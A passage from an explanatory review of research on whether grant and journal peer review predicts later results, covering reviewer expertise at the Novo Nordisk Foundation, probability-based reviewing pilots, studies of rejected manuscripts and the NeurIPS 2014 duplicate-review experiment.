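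There is also a practical objection to rewarding disagreement. Participants saw thirty scores per project, but a real application usually has about three from people who have read it closely. Most of the variation in single scores comes from the reviewers, so scores will often be divided because a proposal happened to get one harsh reviewer and one generous one. A funder would also have to use the scores from before the meeting, because discussion removes more than half of the gap between reviewers.

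Another approach is to keep the average but account for its uncertainty when ranking proposals. Reviewers agree least about proposals near the funding line, so Heyard, Ott and colleagues developed a method that does this for the Swiss National Science Foundation in *A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias*.

### Asking for probabilities

An overall score combines how likely a project is to work with how much it would matter if it did. In late 2023 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, and Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran a small pilot in which reviewers judged the two separately. Wu's *Predicting Progress* describes the results.

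The pilot used five short proposals for large life-science projects, and the organisers told reviewers to assume that each would receive $50 million over five years. The organisers and each proposal's authors agreed on two milestones, one fairly safe and one more ambitious. Reviewers estimated the probability that the project would reach each milestone before 2031, then rated the scientific and social impact if it did on a scale from 1 to 10. Each point on the scale represented twice the impact of the point below.

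The doubling matters because it changes which projects look best. For one proposal, reviewers gave the safe milestone an average probability of success of 88% and a scientific impact score of 6.4, and the ambitious one 36% and 8.2. If we multiply probability by score as though the scale were linear, the safe milestone comes out ahead, 5.6 to 3.0. But each extra point doubles the impact, so the ambitious milestone's 1.8-point lead means about 3.5 times the impact. After accounting for its lower chance of success, it is worth about 1.4 times as much as the safe one.

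The same arithmetic applies when reviewers disagree. If one gives a proposal a 9 and another gives it a 3, and each is equally likely to be right, its expected impact is about four times that of a proposal with two 6s, though both average 6. Wu adds that scores at the NIH and the National Science Foundation tend to bunch near the good end of the scale, so a very bad score pulls the average further than a very good one can.

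Most reviewers liked the method, and several said it made them separate questions they usually blur together. Others felt they were guessing, mainly because the proposals gave few details of their methods. Some milestones were also worded so loosely that a team could technically reach them without achieving much.

The pilot had 19 completed reviews, no control group and no panel discussion, so it can't show whether reviewers who give probabilities predict better than those who give scores. Milestone forecasts are, in principle, easier to check than scores, because a project either reaches the milestone by the deadline or it doesn't. Impact forecasts are less of an improvement, because the organisers defined the right answer as the average score that judges would give in 2032, which is another round of peer review. The organisers also had no money to fund the proposals, so nobody will be able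 to check the forecasts unless someone else pays for the projects.

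## Whether specialists predict better than other reviewers

Funders try to send each proposal to reviewers who work on its subject, because they assume these reviewers will predict its results better than other scientists would. The NIH studies couldn't test this assumption because their data included only each panel's final score, which averages specialists' ratings with everyone else's.

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, could see who had scored each proposal made to the Novo Nordisk Foundation between 2012 and 2018. The foundation is a private Danish funder that mainly supports medical and life-science research. Its staff assign each proposal to at least two members of a standing committee, who independently score it from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The committee then meets and recommends which proposals to fund. Franzoni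 and colleagues used only the scores from before the meeting, adjusted each for the average in its funding call, and sorted the results into fifths, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

The paper covers 5,769 proposals but gives two figures for the number of evaluations, 16,636 and 6,636. The larger one must be right, because it matches the tables and the smaller one would mean little more than one reviewer per proposal. The number of reviewers is less certain, because the paper reports 72 and Franzoni and colleagues' conference slides give 75.

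### Measuring expertise from texts

For each pairing of a reviewer and a proposal, the researchers measured how close the proposal was to the reviewer's own work. They used BERT, a language model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. They made one list from the proposal's title and summary and another from the titles and abstracts of the reviewer's earlier papers. They then compared the lists by *cosine similarity*, which depends on the angle between them when drawn as arrows. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction and have a similarity of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have a similarity of 0.

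In the foundation's data, the similarity measure ranged from 0.285 to 0.957. Franzoni and colleagues counted a reviewer as an expert on a proposal if the reviewer's similarity to it was in the top quarter of all pairings, at 0.829 or more, so the same person could be an expert on one proposal but not another. They give the example of an endocrinologist who studies metabolism, whose similarity was 0.93 to a proposal on treating pre-diabetes in obese patients and 0.41 to one on brain disorders.

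This measures how close a reviewer's own research is to the subject, not how skilled the reviewer is, so a mediocre scientist who has published a lot on pre-diabetes would count as a specialist on it.

### Allowing for proposals that were never funded

Franzoni and colleagues had scores for every proposal but results only for the funded ones. As at the NIH, the few proposals that were funded despite a poor score probably had strengths the score didn't reflect, which makes the scores look less informative than they are.

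The researchers corrected for this with a two-stage method that the economist James Heckman published in 1979. In the first stage, they estimated each proposal's chance of funding from its score, the amount requested, the share of proposals rejected in the same call and other characteristics. In the second, they related the funded projects' results to their scores and added a term called the inverse Mills ratio, which is larger when the funding was less likely:

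inverse Mills ratio = φ(z) / p

Here *p* is the estimated chance of funding, *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. The ratio φ(z)/*p* is about 0.2 for a proposal with a 90% chance and about 1.8 for one with a 10% chance. By the paper's estimates, a funded project that had a 10% chance would be expected to get about twice as many citations as one that had a 90% chance and the same score and characteristics. This difference is how the method accounts for whatever the committee saw in the less likely project.

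The method also needs something that affects a proposal's chance of funding but not its later results. Otherwise the correction depends entirely on assuming that the unseen factors follow a bell curve. Franzoni and colleagues used the reviewer's workload, measured as the number of proposals the reviewer scored in the same month, which ranged from 1 to 189. They argue that busy reviewers give noisier scores and have little control over how many proposals they receive.

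The assumption is plausible but not secure. The paper finds that a heavier reviewer workload goes with a lower chance of funding. Tired reviewers might pick the wrong winners, but it isn't obvious why they would pick fewer. The likelier reason is that workloads rise when a call attracts many applicants. If popular calls also attract better or worse science, workload is related to results. The researchers reduce this problem by controlling for competition, the year and the type of grant. An ordinary regression without the correction gave the same pattern, so the main finding doesn't depend on the assumption about workload.

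### What the scores predicted

When reviewers' expertise was not taken into account, their scores were weakly related to citations and had no statistically significant relation to the number of papers, to citations adjusted for field and year, or to attention in the press, social media and policy documents.

Specialists' scores predicted results. According to the paper, a score one fifth worse from a specialist was associated with 20% fewer publications, 63% fewer citations and 44% less public attention. These percentages are too large because they treat differences in logarithms as percentages. For citations, the difference in logarithms is −0.625, and exp(−0.625) is 0.535, which means about 46% fewer citations. The corrected figures for publications and attention are 18% and 35%. For the other reviewers, a score one fifth worse was associated with about 8% fewer citations, which is not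 distinguishable from zero.

The same pattern appears without any modelling. The table gives the typical number of citations for funded projects, converted from the average logarithms in the paper.

| Score (1 = best fifth) | Specialists' evaluations | Typical citations | Other evaluations | Typical citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 413 | 28 | 823 | 42 |
| 2 | 195 | 14 | 639 | 50 |
| 3 | 60 | 17 | 132 | 55 |
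| 4 | 8 | 6 | 97 | 34 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 122 | 52 |

Projects that specialists put in the top fifth typically had twice as many citations as those they put in the second fifth. For other reviewers, the score made no consistent difference to citations.

Even specialists' scores left most of the variation in citations unexplained. Based on the averages in the table, the correlation between score and the logarithm of citations is about 0.12 for specialists and almost exactly zero for other reviewers. The correlation for NIH panels was 0.09, but that was with raw citation counts. Range restriction affects all of these figures, because the foundation funded few proposals that scored badly.

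Franzoni and colleagues say in their slides that evaluations predict results only if the reviewer has high expertise, but their paper's appendix suggests that some expertise helps and high expertise helps more. They divide the pairings into four groups by expertise. In the lowest quarter, scores had no relation to citations. A score one fifth worse went with about 26% fewer citations in the second quarter, 20% fewer in the third and 51% fewer in the top quarter.

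These estimates may be less certain than they look, for two reasons. First, two or three reviewers usually scored each funded project, so the 2,495 evaluations in the regressions cover far fewer outcomes. The paper's tables don't show any adjustment for this, and without one the margins of error would be too narrow. Second, the foundation didn't assign reviewers at random. If specialists tend to receive proposals on mainstream subjects, whose results may be easier to forecast, they will look more skilled than they are. Franzoni and colleagues compared scores given by the same reviewer, which removes differences between reviewers but not between proposals.

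### Whether specialists are right when they say no

Franzoni and colleagues also measured how far each score was from the result. They divided the funded projects into fifths again, this time by outcome, and took the difference between the fifth where a project finished and the fifth where the reviewer had placed it. If a reviewer put a project in the top fifth and it finished in the fourth fifth from the top, the error was 3.

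On average, specialists made larger errors than other reviewers. They did better when they gave poor scores and worse when they gave the best ones. Franzoni and colleagues conclude that experts are accurate when they say "no" but tend to overestimate proposals when they say "yes".

The measure itself produces much of this pattern. About half of the evaluations of funded projects had scores in the top fifth, but only a fifth of projects can finish in the top fifth for outcomes. Most of the top scores would therefore have counted as errors even if the reviewers had ranked the projects perfectly. The last column of this table, which is not from the paper, gives the average error if scores and outcomes were unrelated and each outcome fifth were equally likely.

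| Score given | Specialists' error | Other reviewers' error | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.97 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 2.10 | 2.0 |

These errors are for citations. Other reviewers did about as well as guessing, whatever score they gave. Specialists did better than guessing when they gave the worst scores and slightly worse than guessing when they gave the best ones. An error of 2.20 for a top score means that specialists' top-scored projects ranked, on average, just below the middle of the funded projects.

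Specialists can rank proposals better than other reviewers and still make larger errors, because they put projects in roughly the right order but score them all too high. At every score, the projects specialists reviewed were cited less than those reviewed by others. This gap remained when Franzoni and colleagues controlled for grant size, and the projects specialists reviewed also had fewer citations after adjustment for field and year. Specialists gave a top score to 22% of all their proposals, compared with 17% for other reviewers. These results fit the view that reviewers overrate work in their own area.

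The evidence that specialists are right when they rate a proposal poorly is weaker than the paper suggests. Only 14 of their evaluations of funded projects are in the worst two fifths, and the estimates for those scores come largely from extending a straight line through the better ones. Those 14 evaluations are also of proposals that the committee funded despite a specialist's objection, and nobody knows how the many proposals that specialists helped to reject would have done.

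Franzoni and colleagues considered whether specialists make large errors because they like risky ideas, which often fail. In the later proposals, whose novelty they could measure from the references, specialists did not generally favour novel work. They couldn't test the remaining explanations, which are that specialists exaggerate the importance of their field, favour proposals that confirm what they already believe, or deliberately promote their own area.

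### Eminent reviewers

Reviewers with a paper in *Science* or *Nature* also had more influence on which proposals the foundation funded, but their scores predicted results no better than anyone else's. Their predictions may have been slightly worse for three of the four outcomes, though the evidence for this is weak. Having such a paper was almost unrelated to expertise on the proposal (a correlation of 0.04), so a committee chosen for eminence would not necessarily know much about the proposals it reviews.

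Evidence from Italy suggests the opposite. Makany and Zinovyeva studied the country's national system for academic promotions, which assigns evaluators to committees at random. According to the abstract of *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, committees with better-published members chose candidates who later received more citations and advanced faster. Because evaluators were assigned at random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Novo Nordisk data.

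But a promotion committee judges people, whose past citations are a good guide to their future ones, while a grant reviewer judges a plan. Makany and Zinovyeva also report that better-published evaluators made their colleagues work harder and moved the whole committee towards criteria based on impact. A committee that gives more weight to citations will probably choose people who go on to be cited, whether or not its members see anything that others miss. The full paper has not yet circulated, so other researchers can't check how large the effect is. The abstract does report that serving for two years reduced an evaluator's own output by about 20% of a typical year's publications.

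### Harsher marks for familiar subjects

Specialists at the Novo Nordisk Foundation scored slightly generously, but specialists in the best-known experiment on expertise scored harshly. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a competition for research ideas on endocrine disease at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers, only some of whom worked on the disease, and randomly assigned each 15 of the 150 proposals. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 (best) for its likely impact on patients, care or research.

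Boudreau and colleagues measured the distance between a proposal and a reviewer's work by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's publications, using the standard terms that librarians use to index medical papers. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. After adjusting for proposal quality and reviewer strictness, the researchers found that scores were 0.86 points lower for the closest pairings than for the most distant ones. Scores typically varied by 1.7 points after the same adjustments.

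Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations for why reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. If reviewers were marking down competitors, the effect should have been concentrated in very close proposals or in novel proposals in the reviewer's own area, but it rose steadily with closeness and didn't depend on novelty. If distant reviewers were less certain, their scores should have been more scattered, but they weren't. The researchers favour the third explanation, that specialists notice more in a proposal, and most of what they notice is problems. An outsider can see why a treatment would be valuable but may not know that the method has already failed in three other laboratories.

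Real grant reviews have shown the same tendency. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best, according to Krisch in *Tough Crowd*. A trial at three medical journals, described by Boudreau (2026) in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, suggests that expert scrutiny can change decisions. Its organisers randomly added a librarian, as an expert on literature searches, to the reviewers of some review articles. The journals were 13.8 percentage points more likely to reject those articles after the first round. The trial can't separate the effect of the librarian's expertise from that of having one more reviewer.

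None of this shows that the harsher scores were better forecasts, because Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of how good the proposals were. They calculated that ranking the proposals by the closest reviewers' scores would move each one by about 32 places out of 150. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50 places on average. Some of the 32-place shift must come from using fewer reviewers, which makes any ranking noisier.

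### Novel proposals

The same experiment is often cited as evidence that reviewers give novel proposals lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose slightly with novelty at first, then dropped sharply for the most novel fifth of proposals.

This result is much weaker than the one about distance. The researchers could randomly assign reviewers but not novelty, so the most novel proposals may have been worse, as they acknowledge. The estimate also depends on the controls. With all of them, the drop in score from the least to the most novel proposal was 2.67 points. Without any, it was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues interpret the larger drop as a sign that the controls remove misleading influences. But the estimate comes from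 689 scores, or about 50 proposals at the usual 14 scores each, and the controls include the individual keywords. With so many controls and so few proposals, a handful of proposals could determine the result.

### How knowledge and favouritism combine

Research on NIH panels found that reviewers' familiarity with applicants has both benefits and drawbacks. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li checked whether panel members had cited an applicant's earlier work, and compared funded and rejected applications by tracking later articles with similar titles. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* shows that funding decisions matched later citations more closely when the reviewers worked in related fields and had cited the applicant. Boudreau and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of the study, call it the clearest evidence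 that panels also favour applicants close to their members.

According to Franzoni and colleagues, Li found that panels with familiar members were better at identifying strong proposals but no better at identifying weak ones. This and their own finding that specialists are most reliable when they say no can both be true if specialists also favour proposals in their own area. Suppose a specialist's knowledge adds one point to a strong proposal's score and takes one off a weak one's, while favouritism adds one point to every proposal in the specialist's area. Strong proposals then gain two points and weak ones gain nothing, so the panel looks better at spotting strong work but no better at rejecting weak work, as in Li's study.

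A bad score from this specialist is more informative to the funder than a good one. A good score could reflect either merit or favouritism, but a specialist who gives a bad score has found enough wrong with the proposal to outweigh the favouritism. This matches what Franzoni and colleagues report, although their evidence on bad scores is thin.

Reviewers in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment had much less reason or opportunity to favour particular applicants. They didn't know who the applicants were, couldn't choose whom they reviewed and wouldn't have to face them later. They could still have favoured their own subject, but if they did, the flaws they noticed lowered their scores by more than favouritism raised them. At the foundation and at the NIH, reviewers know who has applied. This probably explains part of why specialists were harsh in the experiment and generous at the foundation,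 but the studies differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much.

How harshly specialists score on average is also separate from how well they predict. If a specialist gives three proposals 3, 5 and 7 out of 10 and an outsider gives them 6, 6 and 6, the specialist is harsher but may have the order exactly right. Harshness becomes a problem when a funder combines specialists' scores with outsiders' scores. On Boudreau and colleagues' estimate, replacing one distant reviewer with a close one would lower a three-person average by up to 0.29 points, so two equally good proposals could end up on opposite sides of the funding line because only one had a specialist reviewer.

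Adding more specialists wouldn't fix this, because averaging reduces only random errors. If ten specialists all overrate their field by half a point, so does their average. Franzoni and colleagues warn that grouping experts together could make the problem worse. A funder could instead compare specialists' scores only within each area, and let people outside those areas choose between them. The studies suggest this arrangement but don't test it.

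Relying on specialists would also require funders to find them. Abramo and D'Angelo (2025), in *Peer review research assessment*, compared the reviewers in Italy's national research assessment with the work they judged and found that their expertise varied considerably across fields. Franzoni and colleagues recommend bringing in external reviewers when a proposal falls beyond a standing committee's knowledge, because non-specialists tend to undervalue good proposals.

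### The randomised follow-up

Franzoni has since designed an experiment to remove the main weakness of the Novo Nordisk study, that staff chose who reviewed what. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025), an entry in the American Economic Association's registry of trials, describes the plan. Each participant is a biomedical scientist at least minimally competent to judge several proposals, including one close to their own work and one further away. The researchers randomly assign each scientist a close or distant proposal and ask for a forecast of its results, such as publications, citations, press mentions and clinical collaborations. They then compare the forecasts with what the projects produced.

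Random assignment means specialists won't get easier proposals on average. But if the projects have already finished, specialists may know how some of them turned out, which would make them look like better forecasters than they are. The experiment will also compare averaged forecasts from specialists with those from other reviewers, which could show whether specialists share a bias that averaging can't remove.

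Franzoni planned for at least 490 forecasts, enough to detect a difference in error of 0.1 when errors typically vary by about 0.27. The experiment could miss a smaller advantage for specialists. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026) also paid other researchers to guess the experiment's outcome in a survey, *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*. They said the experiment would run until mid-March 2026, but they had not published any results by early October.

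## Journal submissions followed after acceptance or rejection

The Novo Nordisk study, like those at the NIH, had results only for funded proposals. Rejected journal submissions are easier to follow, because most are published elsewhere. In one sample, three leading medical journals rejected 946 manuscripts, and other journals later published 757 (80%) of them, according to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), a news report on the study. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (Jackson et al., 2011) found that other journals published 73% of the manuscripts rejected by the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. These 243 papers appeared in 84 different journals.

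Authors have also finished the research before a journal sees it, so the journal's decision can't determine whether the experiment works, whereas a grant decision sometimes can. However, some rejected manuscripts are never published. Jackson and colleagues found that papers rejected after review were 1.5 times as likely to be published eventually as papers rejected without review. The missing manuscripts are therefore disproportionately those that editors thought least of, and leaving them out probably makes the journal's judgment look worse than it was.

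### Citations that the journal itself brings

A journal's decision affects how many people read a paper. Suppose a leading journal's accepted papers average 200 citations and its rejected papers, published elsewhere, average 80. If appearing in the leading journal raises a paper's citations by half, the accepted papers would have averaged about 133 elsewhere. The journal's prestige would then account for about 67 of the 120-citation gap, and its judgment for about 53.

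Simple comparisons of accepted and rejected papers don't separate reviewers' ability to pick better papers from the effect of a journal's prestige on citations. Jackson and colleagues found that accepted papers had a relative citation rate of 1.6, against 1.1 for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that accepted articles at the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* averaged 34.4 citations, while rejected manuscripts that other journals published averaged 13.7. Prestige is less likely to explain this second gap, because 57% of the rejected manuscripts appeared in journals with a higher impact factor (the average number of recent citations per paper). Only 38% of these were cited more than the articles that the original journal published in the same year.

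Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, compared rejected papers with other papers in the journal that eventually published them, which controlled for journal prestige. The rejected papers received on average 40% as many citations as the median paper in their new journal. For 93% of the journals that had rejected papers, those papers fell below that median. Rejection by the first journal therefore predicted fewer citations even among papers that the second journal had accepted.

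Papers that dropped further down the journal rankings before publication had a smaller citation shortfall, as expected if a weak paper is closer to the average paper in a weaker journal. But a paper published in a less suitable journal may also miss the readers most likely to cite it, and in this comparison that loss would look like evidence that the first journal judged well.

Another method is to look only at the rejected papers and check whether those with better reviews were cited more. None of these papers benefited from the journal's name, so a difference in their citations is harder to explain by prestige.

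### Thirty thousand economics papers

*What Do Editors Maximize?* (Card and DellaVigna, 2020), the largest study of this kind, matched about 30,000 anonymized submissions to their later citations. The papers were submitted to four leading economics journals between roughly 2004 and 2013. Economists commonly post drafts online before publication, so the researchers could count citations to drafts as well as to published versions.

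Referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations. Clancy reports that papers with better recommendations were more likely to be among the 2% most cited at their journal. Recommendations also predicted citations among the rejected papers. Rejected papers with good reports may have been cited more partly because good journals later accepted them, but in that case a second set of reviewers had agreed with the first.

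Card and DellaVigna also compared how real editors use this information with how a hypothetical editor would, one who accepts the papers of highest expected quality and treats citations as an unbiased measure of quality. This editor would weight each piece of information by how well it helps to predict citations. Real editors followed the referees closely, roughly as the hypothetical editor would, but they treated prominent people differently than that editor would.

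Papers by highly published authors received more citations than other papers with the same recommendations and the same decision. Suppose two papers receive identical reports, but papers like the first, by a prolific author, usually collect 150 citations, while papers like the second, by a newcomer, collect 100. An editor who selected papers only for their expected citations would favour the first paper more strongly than real editors do.

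This is the opposite of the favouritism that many rejected authors suspect. Referees and editors may hold established authors to a higher standard, perhaps to leave room for newcomers. They may also believe that famous authors attract more citations than their papers deserve, in which case discounting some of those citations is good judgment. Card and DellaVigna's fuller model allows for both explanations, and citation counts can't distinguish between them, because either would leave prolific authors with more citations than the referees' reports predicted. Li and Agha found that NIH reviewers' scores improve predictions based on an applicant's record. In economics, the author's record also improves predictions based on referees' recommendations, so anyone who wanted only to predict citations would use both.

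Editors also gave more weight to highly published referees, although these referees' recommendations predicted citations no better than other referees' did. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had the same problem with reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature*.

Journal prestige could still have inflated the overall relation between recommendations and citations, because good recommendations lead to publication in a leading journal. Card and DellaVigna therefore extended their model to allow publication to affect citations directly.

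Taking longer over a decision does not seem to help editors much. In a later working paper with other economists, Card and DellaVigna found that editors took longest when the chance of a positive decision was near 50%. Papers that editors rejected slowly were better than those they rejected quickly, while papers they slowly invited for revision were worse than those they invited quickly. But the researchers estimated that editors gained only modest extra information by waiting, and that it had little effect on the quality of their decisions. This fits the difficulty that grant panels have near the funding line, where giving an application more attention may not make the decision clearer.

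### The fourteen most cited papers

The best-known failure of journal review comes from a much smaller study, *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014), which followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals accepted 62. They rejected the 14 papers that went on to receive the most citations, but accepted the 15th most cited.

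The three journals did not all reject each of the 14. An author submits to one journal at a time, and only one of the 14 was rejected twice. The paper's counts differ slightly from the news reports. Siler and colleagues say 808 manuscripts were eventually published, but the 62 accepted papers and the 757 published elsewhere total 819. The difference is too small to affect the main result.

The journals' failure to accept any of the 14 most cited papers is weaker evidence against them than it sounds, because they accepted only 62 of the 808 papers that were published, or 7.7%. If they had chosen at random, they would have accepted about one of the top 14 on average and missed all 14 about a third of the time. If they had been twice as likely to accept one of these papers as an ordinary one, they would still have missed them all about 10% of the time, and at three times as likely, about 3%.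 So the study is good evidence that the journals were not very good at spotting the most cited papers, but it doesn't show that they were worse than chance. Publication in a leading journal also brings a paper extra citations, which gave accepted papers an advantage in reaching the top 14 and makes the journals' record look somewhat worse.

Editors rejected 12 of the 14 without sending them out for review, a practice called *desk rejection*, so referees had little to do with these mistakes. Editors desk-rejected 722 manuscripts in total, as Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) also reports. That was about three-quarters of all rejections, so we'd expect about 11 of any 14 rejected papers to have been desk-rejected. An editor's first look therefore seems not to have predicted which rejected papers would become the most cited, even though desk-rejected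 papers received fewer citations on average than those sent to referees.

Other leading journals leave most of the selection to editors. According to a University of Vermont news release on five years of data, editors rejected about 80% of submissions to *Science* and over 70% of submissions to *Science Advances* before review. A study of referees' scores at such journals tests only the last stage of selection.

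The medical referees' scores predicted citations, but weakly. Clancy describes the analysis as covering 139 submissions with at least two reviews, of which the journals rejected 89 and accepted 40, leaving ten unexplained. Among the rejected papers, those with better scores tended to receive more citations. The same was true of the accepted papers, but that relation could have been due to chance. This uncertain result is little evidence against a relation, because a study of 40 papers has a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value is about 0.43 or more, far stronger than any the NIH studies found.

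None of the rejected papers that became highly cited took more than 500 days from first submission to appear in another journal, while some other rejected papers took up to about 2,000. Clancy suggests that the next journal may have recognised the papers' quality quickly, or that encouraging reports led authors to resubmit quickly. Authors who believed in their work may also have been more persistent, and desk rejection is quick, which lets authors try again sooner. A mistaken rejection by a journal does much less harm than one by a funder, because a rejected proposal may never become research.

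The share of correct acceptances can also mislead. Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication*, used later citations to judge decisions at the chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie International Edition*. By one of their estimates, about 78% of its acceptances were correct. They point out that this figure means little without the *base rate*, the share of all submissions that deserved acceptance. If 75% of submissions had been good enough, accepting papers at random would have been right almost as often. If only 30% had been, 78% would be much better than chance. The journal's acceptance rate matters too, because a journal that accepts one paper in ten can take only those its reviewers are surest about, while one that accepts nine in ten will publish most of its weak submissions however good its reviewers are.

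### Sociology reviewers and soundness

Teplitskiy and Bakanic (2016) compared reviewers' scores with later citations for 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published around 1980. According to Clancy, they found a small relation that was not statistically significant. The study is also a chapter of Teplitskiy's dissertation, *Judgments of Scientific Quality and Their Effects on Published Knowledge* (2016).

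Teplitskiy and Bakanic then read a sample of the reviews to see what reviewers had paid attention to. No reviewer explicitly discussed whether a paper would be cited. The choice of topic probably affects a paper's influence a lot, but only about 20% of positive comments and 6% of negative ones concerned it, and positive comments were rare. Most comments gave a general impression, questioned the soundness of the argument or made specific criticisms. The researchers concluded that the reviews didn't predict citations because the reviewers weren't trying to predict them. If that is right, a journal whose articles vary widely in influence has not necessarily reviewed them badly.

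The analysis of the reviews convincingly describes what reviewers wrote, but the missing correlation can be explained without it. If the true correlation were 0.09, as in the NIH data, a study of 167 articles would detect it only about one time in five. The sample also contained only published articles, and this range restriction would have weakened the correlation.

### Novelty at 49 journals

Boudreau's experiment with grant ideas gave only fragile evidence that reviewers punish novelty, though it is often taken to show this. In *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues looked for the same tendency in peer review data from 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They measured a manuscript's novelty by whether its reference list combined journals that authors rarely cite together. For example, a paper that cited a soil science journal and an immunology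 journal would probably count as more novel than one that cited two immunology journals.

More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even among those that reviewers were similarly enthusiastic about. The editors therefore seem to have favored novelty beyond its effect on the reviewers.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Boudreau's reviewers judged plans, and an unusual plan may fail. Journals receive only the unusual projects that researchers completed and thought worth writing up, so most failures drop out before a referee sees them. The studies also measured novelty differently, and a reference list that mixes distant fields may be better evidence that a project is interdisciplinary than that its idea is new.

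Neither study could hold a project's quality constant. Suppose novel manuscripts are better on average, and journals judging on merit alone would accept 50% of them and 30% of the rest. If reviewers' dislike of novelty cut that 50% to 40%, novel manuscripts would still be accepted more often, despite the bias. Conversely, the most novel proposals in Boudreau's data may have been worse, in which case reviewers could have scored them lower without any bias against novelty. The evidence from the 49 journals counts heavily against the general claim that peer review keeps novel work out of print, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a funder's reviewers treat novel proposals fairly.

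### A failed forecast or a different job

Reviewers in other fields and more recent decades judge more than soundness. *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review* (Smith, Kennard and colleagues, 2025) used close reading and large language models to analyse 80,000 reviews of 28,000 manuscripts, including rejected ones, in engineering and the life sciences, and found that novelty and accuracy were the main criteria in both fields. Novelty is more closely related to influence than soundness is, although a new finding may interest nobody.

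Smith and colleagues also found that reviewers weighed the same criteria differently, and that editors responded to the resulting uncertainty by siding with the most negative reviewer. This is a sensible way to avoid publishing errors, but a poor way to find exceptional papers. If each of three reviewers independently supports a good paper 80% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time, an editor who requires all three to support a paper will accept 51% of the good papers and 6% of the weak ones. An editor who follows the majority will accept 90% of the good papers but also 35% of the weak ones. A journal with little space may reasonably prefer the first rule, even though it rejects nearly half of the good papers.

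Reviewers who judged only soundness could still seem to predict influence. Suppose 500 of 1,000 submissions are unsound and never become hits, while 10 of the 500 sound ones do. A reviewer who accepted every sound paper and rejected the rest would raise the share of hits from 1% of submissions to 2% of accepted papers, even with no idea which sound papers will matter. The reviewer's scores would predict citations across all submissions but not among the published articles. The results differed in roughly this way between the economics journals, where researchers followed all submissions, and the sociology journal, where they had only published articles. Range restriction and small samples would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from these studies which explanation is right. To find out, a journal would have to ask referees to judge soundness and likely influence separately.

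*PLOS ONE* instructs its reviewers to assess only whether a manuscript is scientifically valid, so they would not be failing at their task if their judgments predicted citations poorly. Other journals published four-fifths of the manuscripts that the leading medical journals rejected, which suggests that many of these were sound enough to publish. The leading journals' editors must have chosen among sound manuscripts on other grounds, such as importance or suitability for their readers.

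In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, an editor's reply to Siler and colleagues, Bloom (2014) says that *The BMJ*'s editors look for work that will affect clinical practice and interest a broad range of readers, rather than papers likely to be cited. By this standard, rejecting an excellent laboratory study that is later cited hundreds of times may be the right decision. Siler and colleagues accept that the journals they studied may have rejected some papers because they suited specialist journals better.

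But a judgment that a paper will change how doctors treat patients is also a forecast. Citations measure that outcome badly, so the 14 missed papers are not evidence for or against the forecast. A fairer test would check which of the same 1,008 manuscripts, accepted or rejected, went on to change treatment guidelines.

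## Machine-learning conferences that tested their own reviewing

A journal editor usually can't tell whether a different set of referees would have reached the same decision. Machine-learning conferences have tested this by sending some submissions to two separate sets of reviewers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, did so in 2014 and 2021, and its organisers later compared the 2014 scores with citations. At ICML, another large conference, researchers asked authors to rank their own papers and then compared the authors' forecasts with the reviewers'.

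### The same papers before two committees

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014. The programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, picked 170 of them at random for review by two independent committees, an experiment they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and formed one committee per paper from each group. Each committee had at least three reviewers and an area chair, the senior reviewer who oversees a paper. Authors wrote a separate rebuttal to each committee, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee did. Four of the 170 papers dropped out during the process.

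The committees disagreed on 43 of the remaining 166 papers, or 25.9%. This was close to what people had expected. Cortes had guessed 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median guess on a public forecasting site was about 30%. People were alarmed when the same result was stated another way, that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

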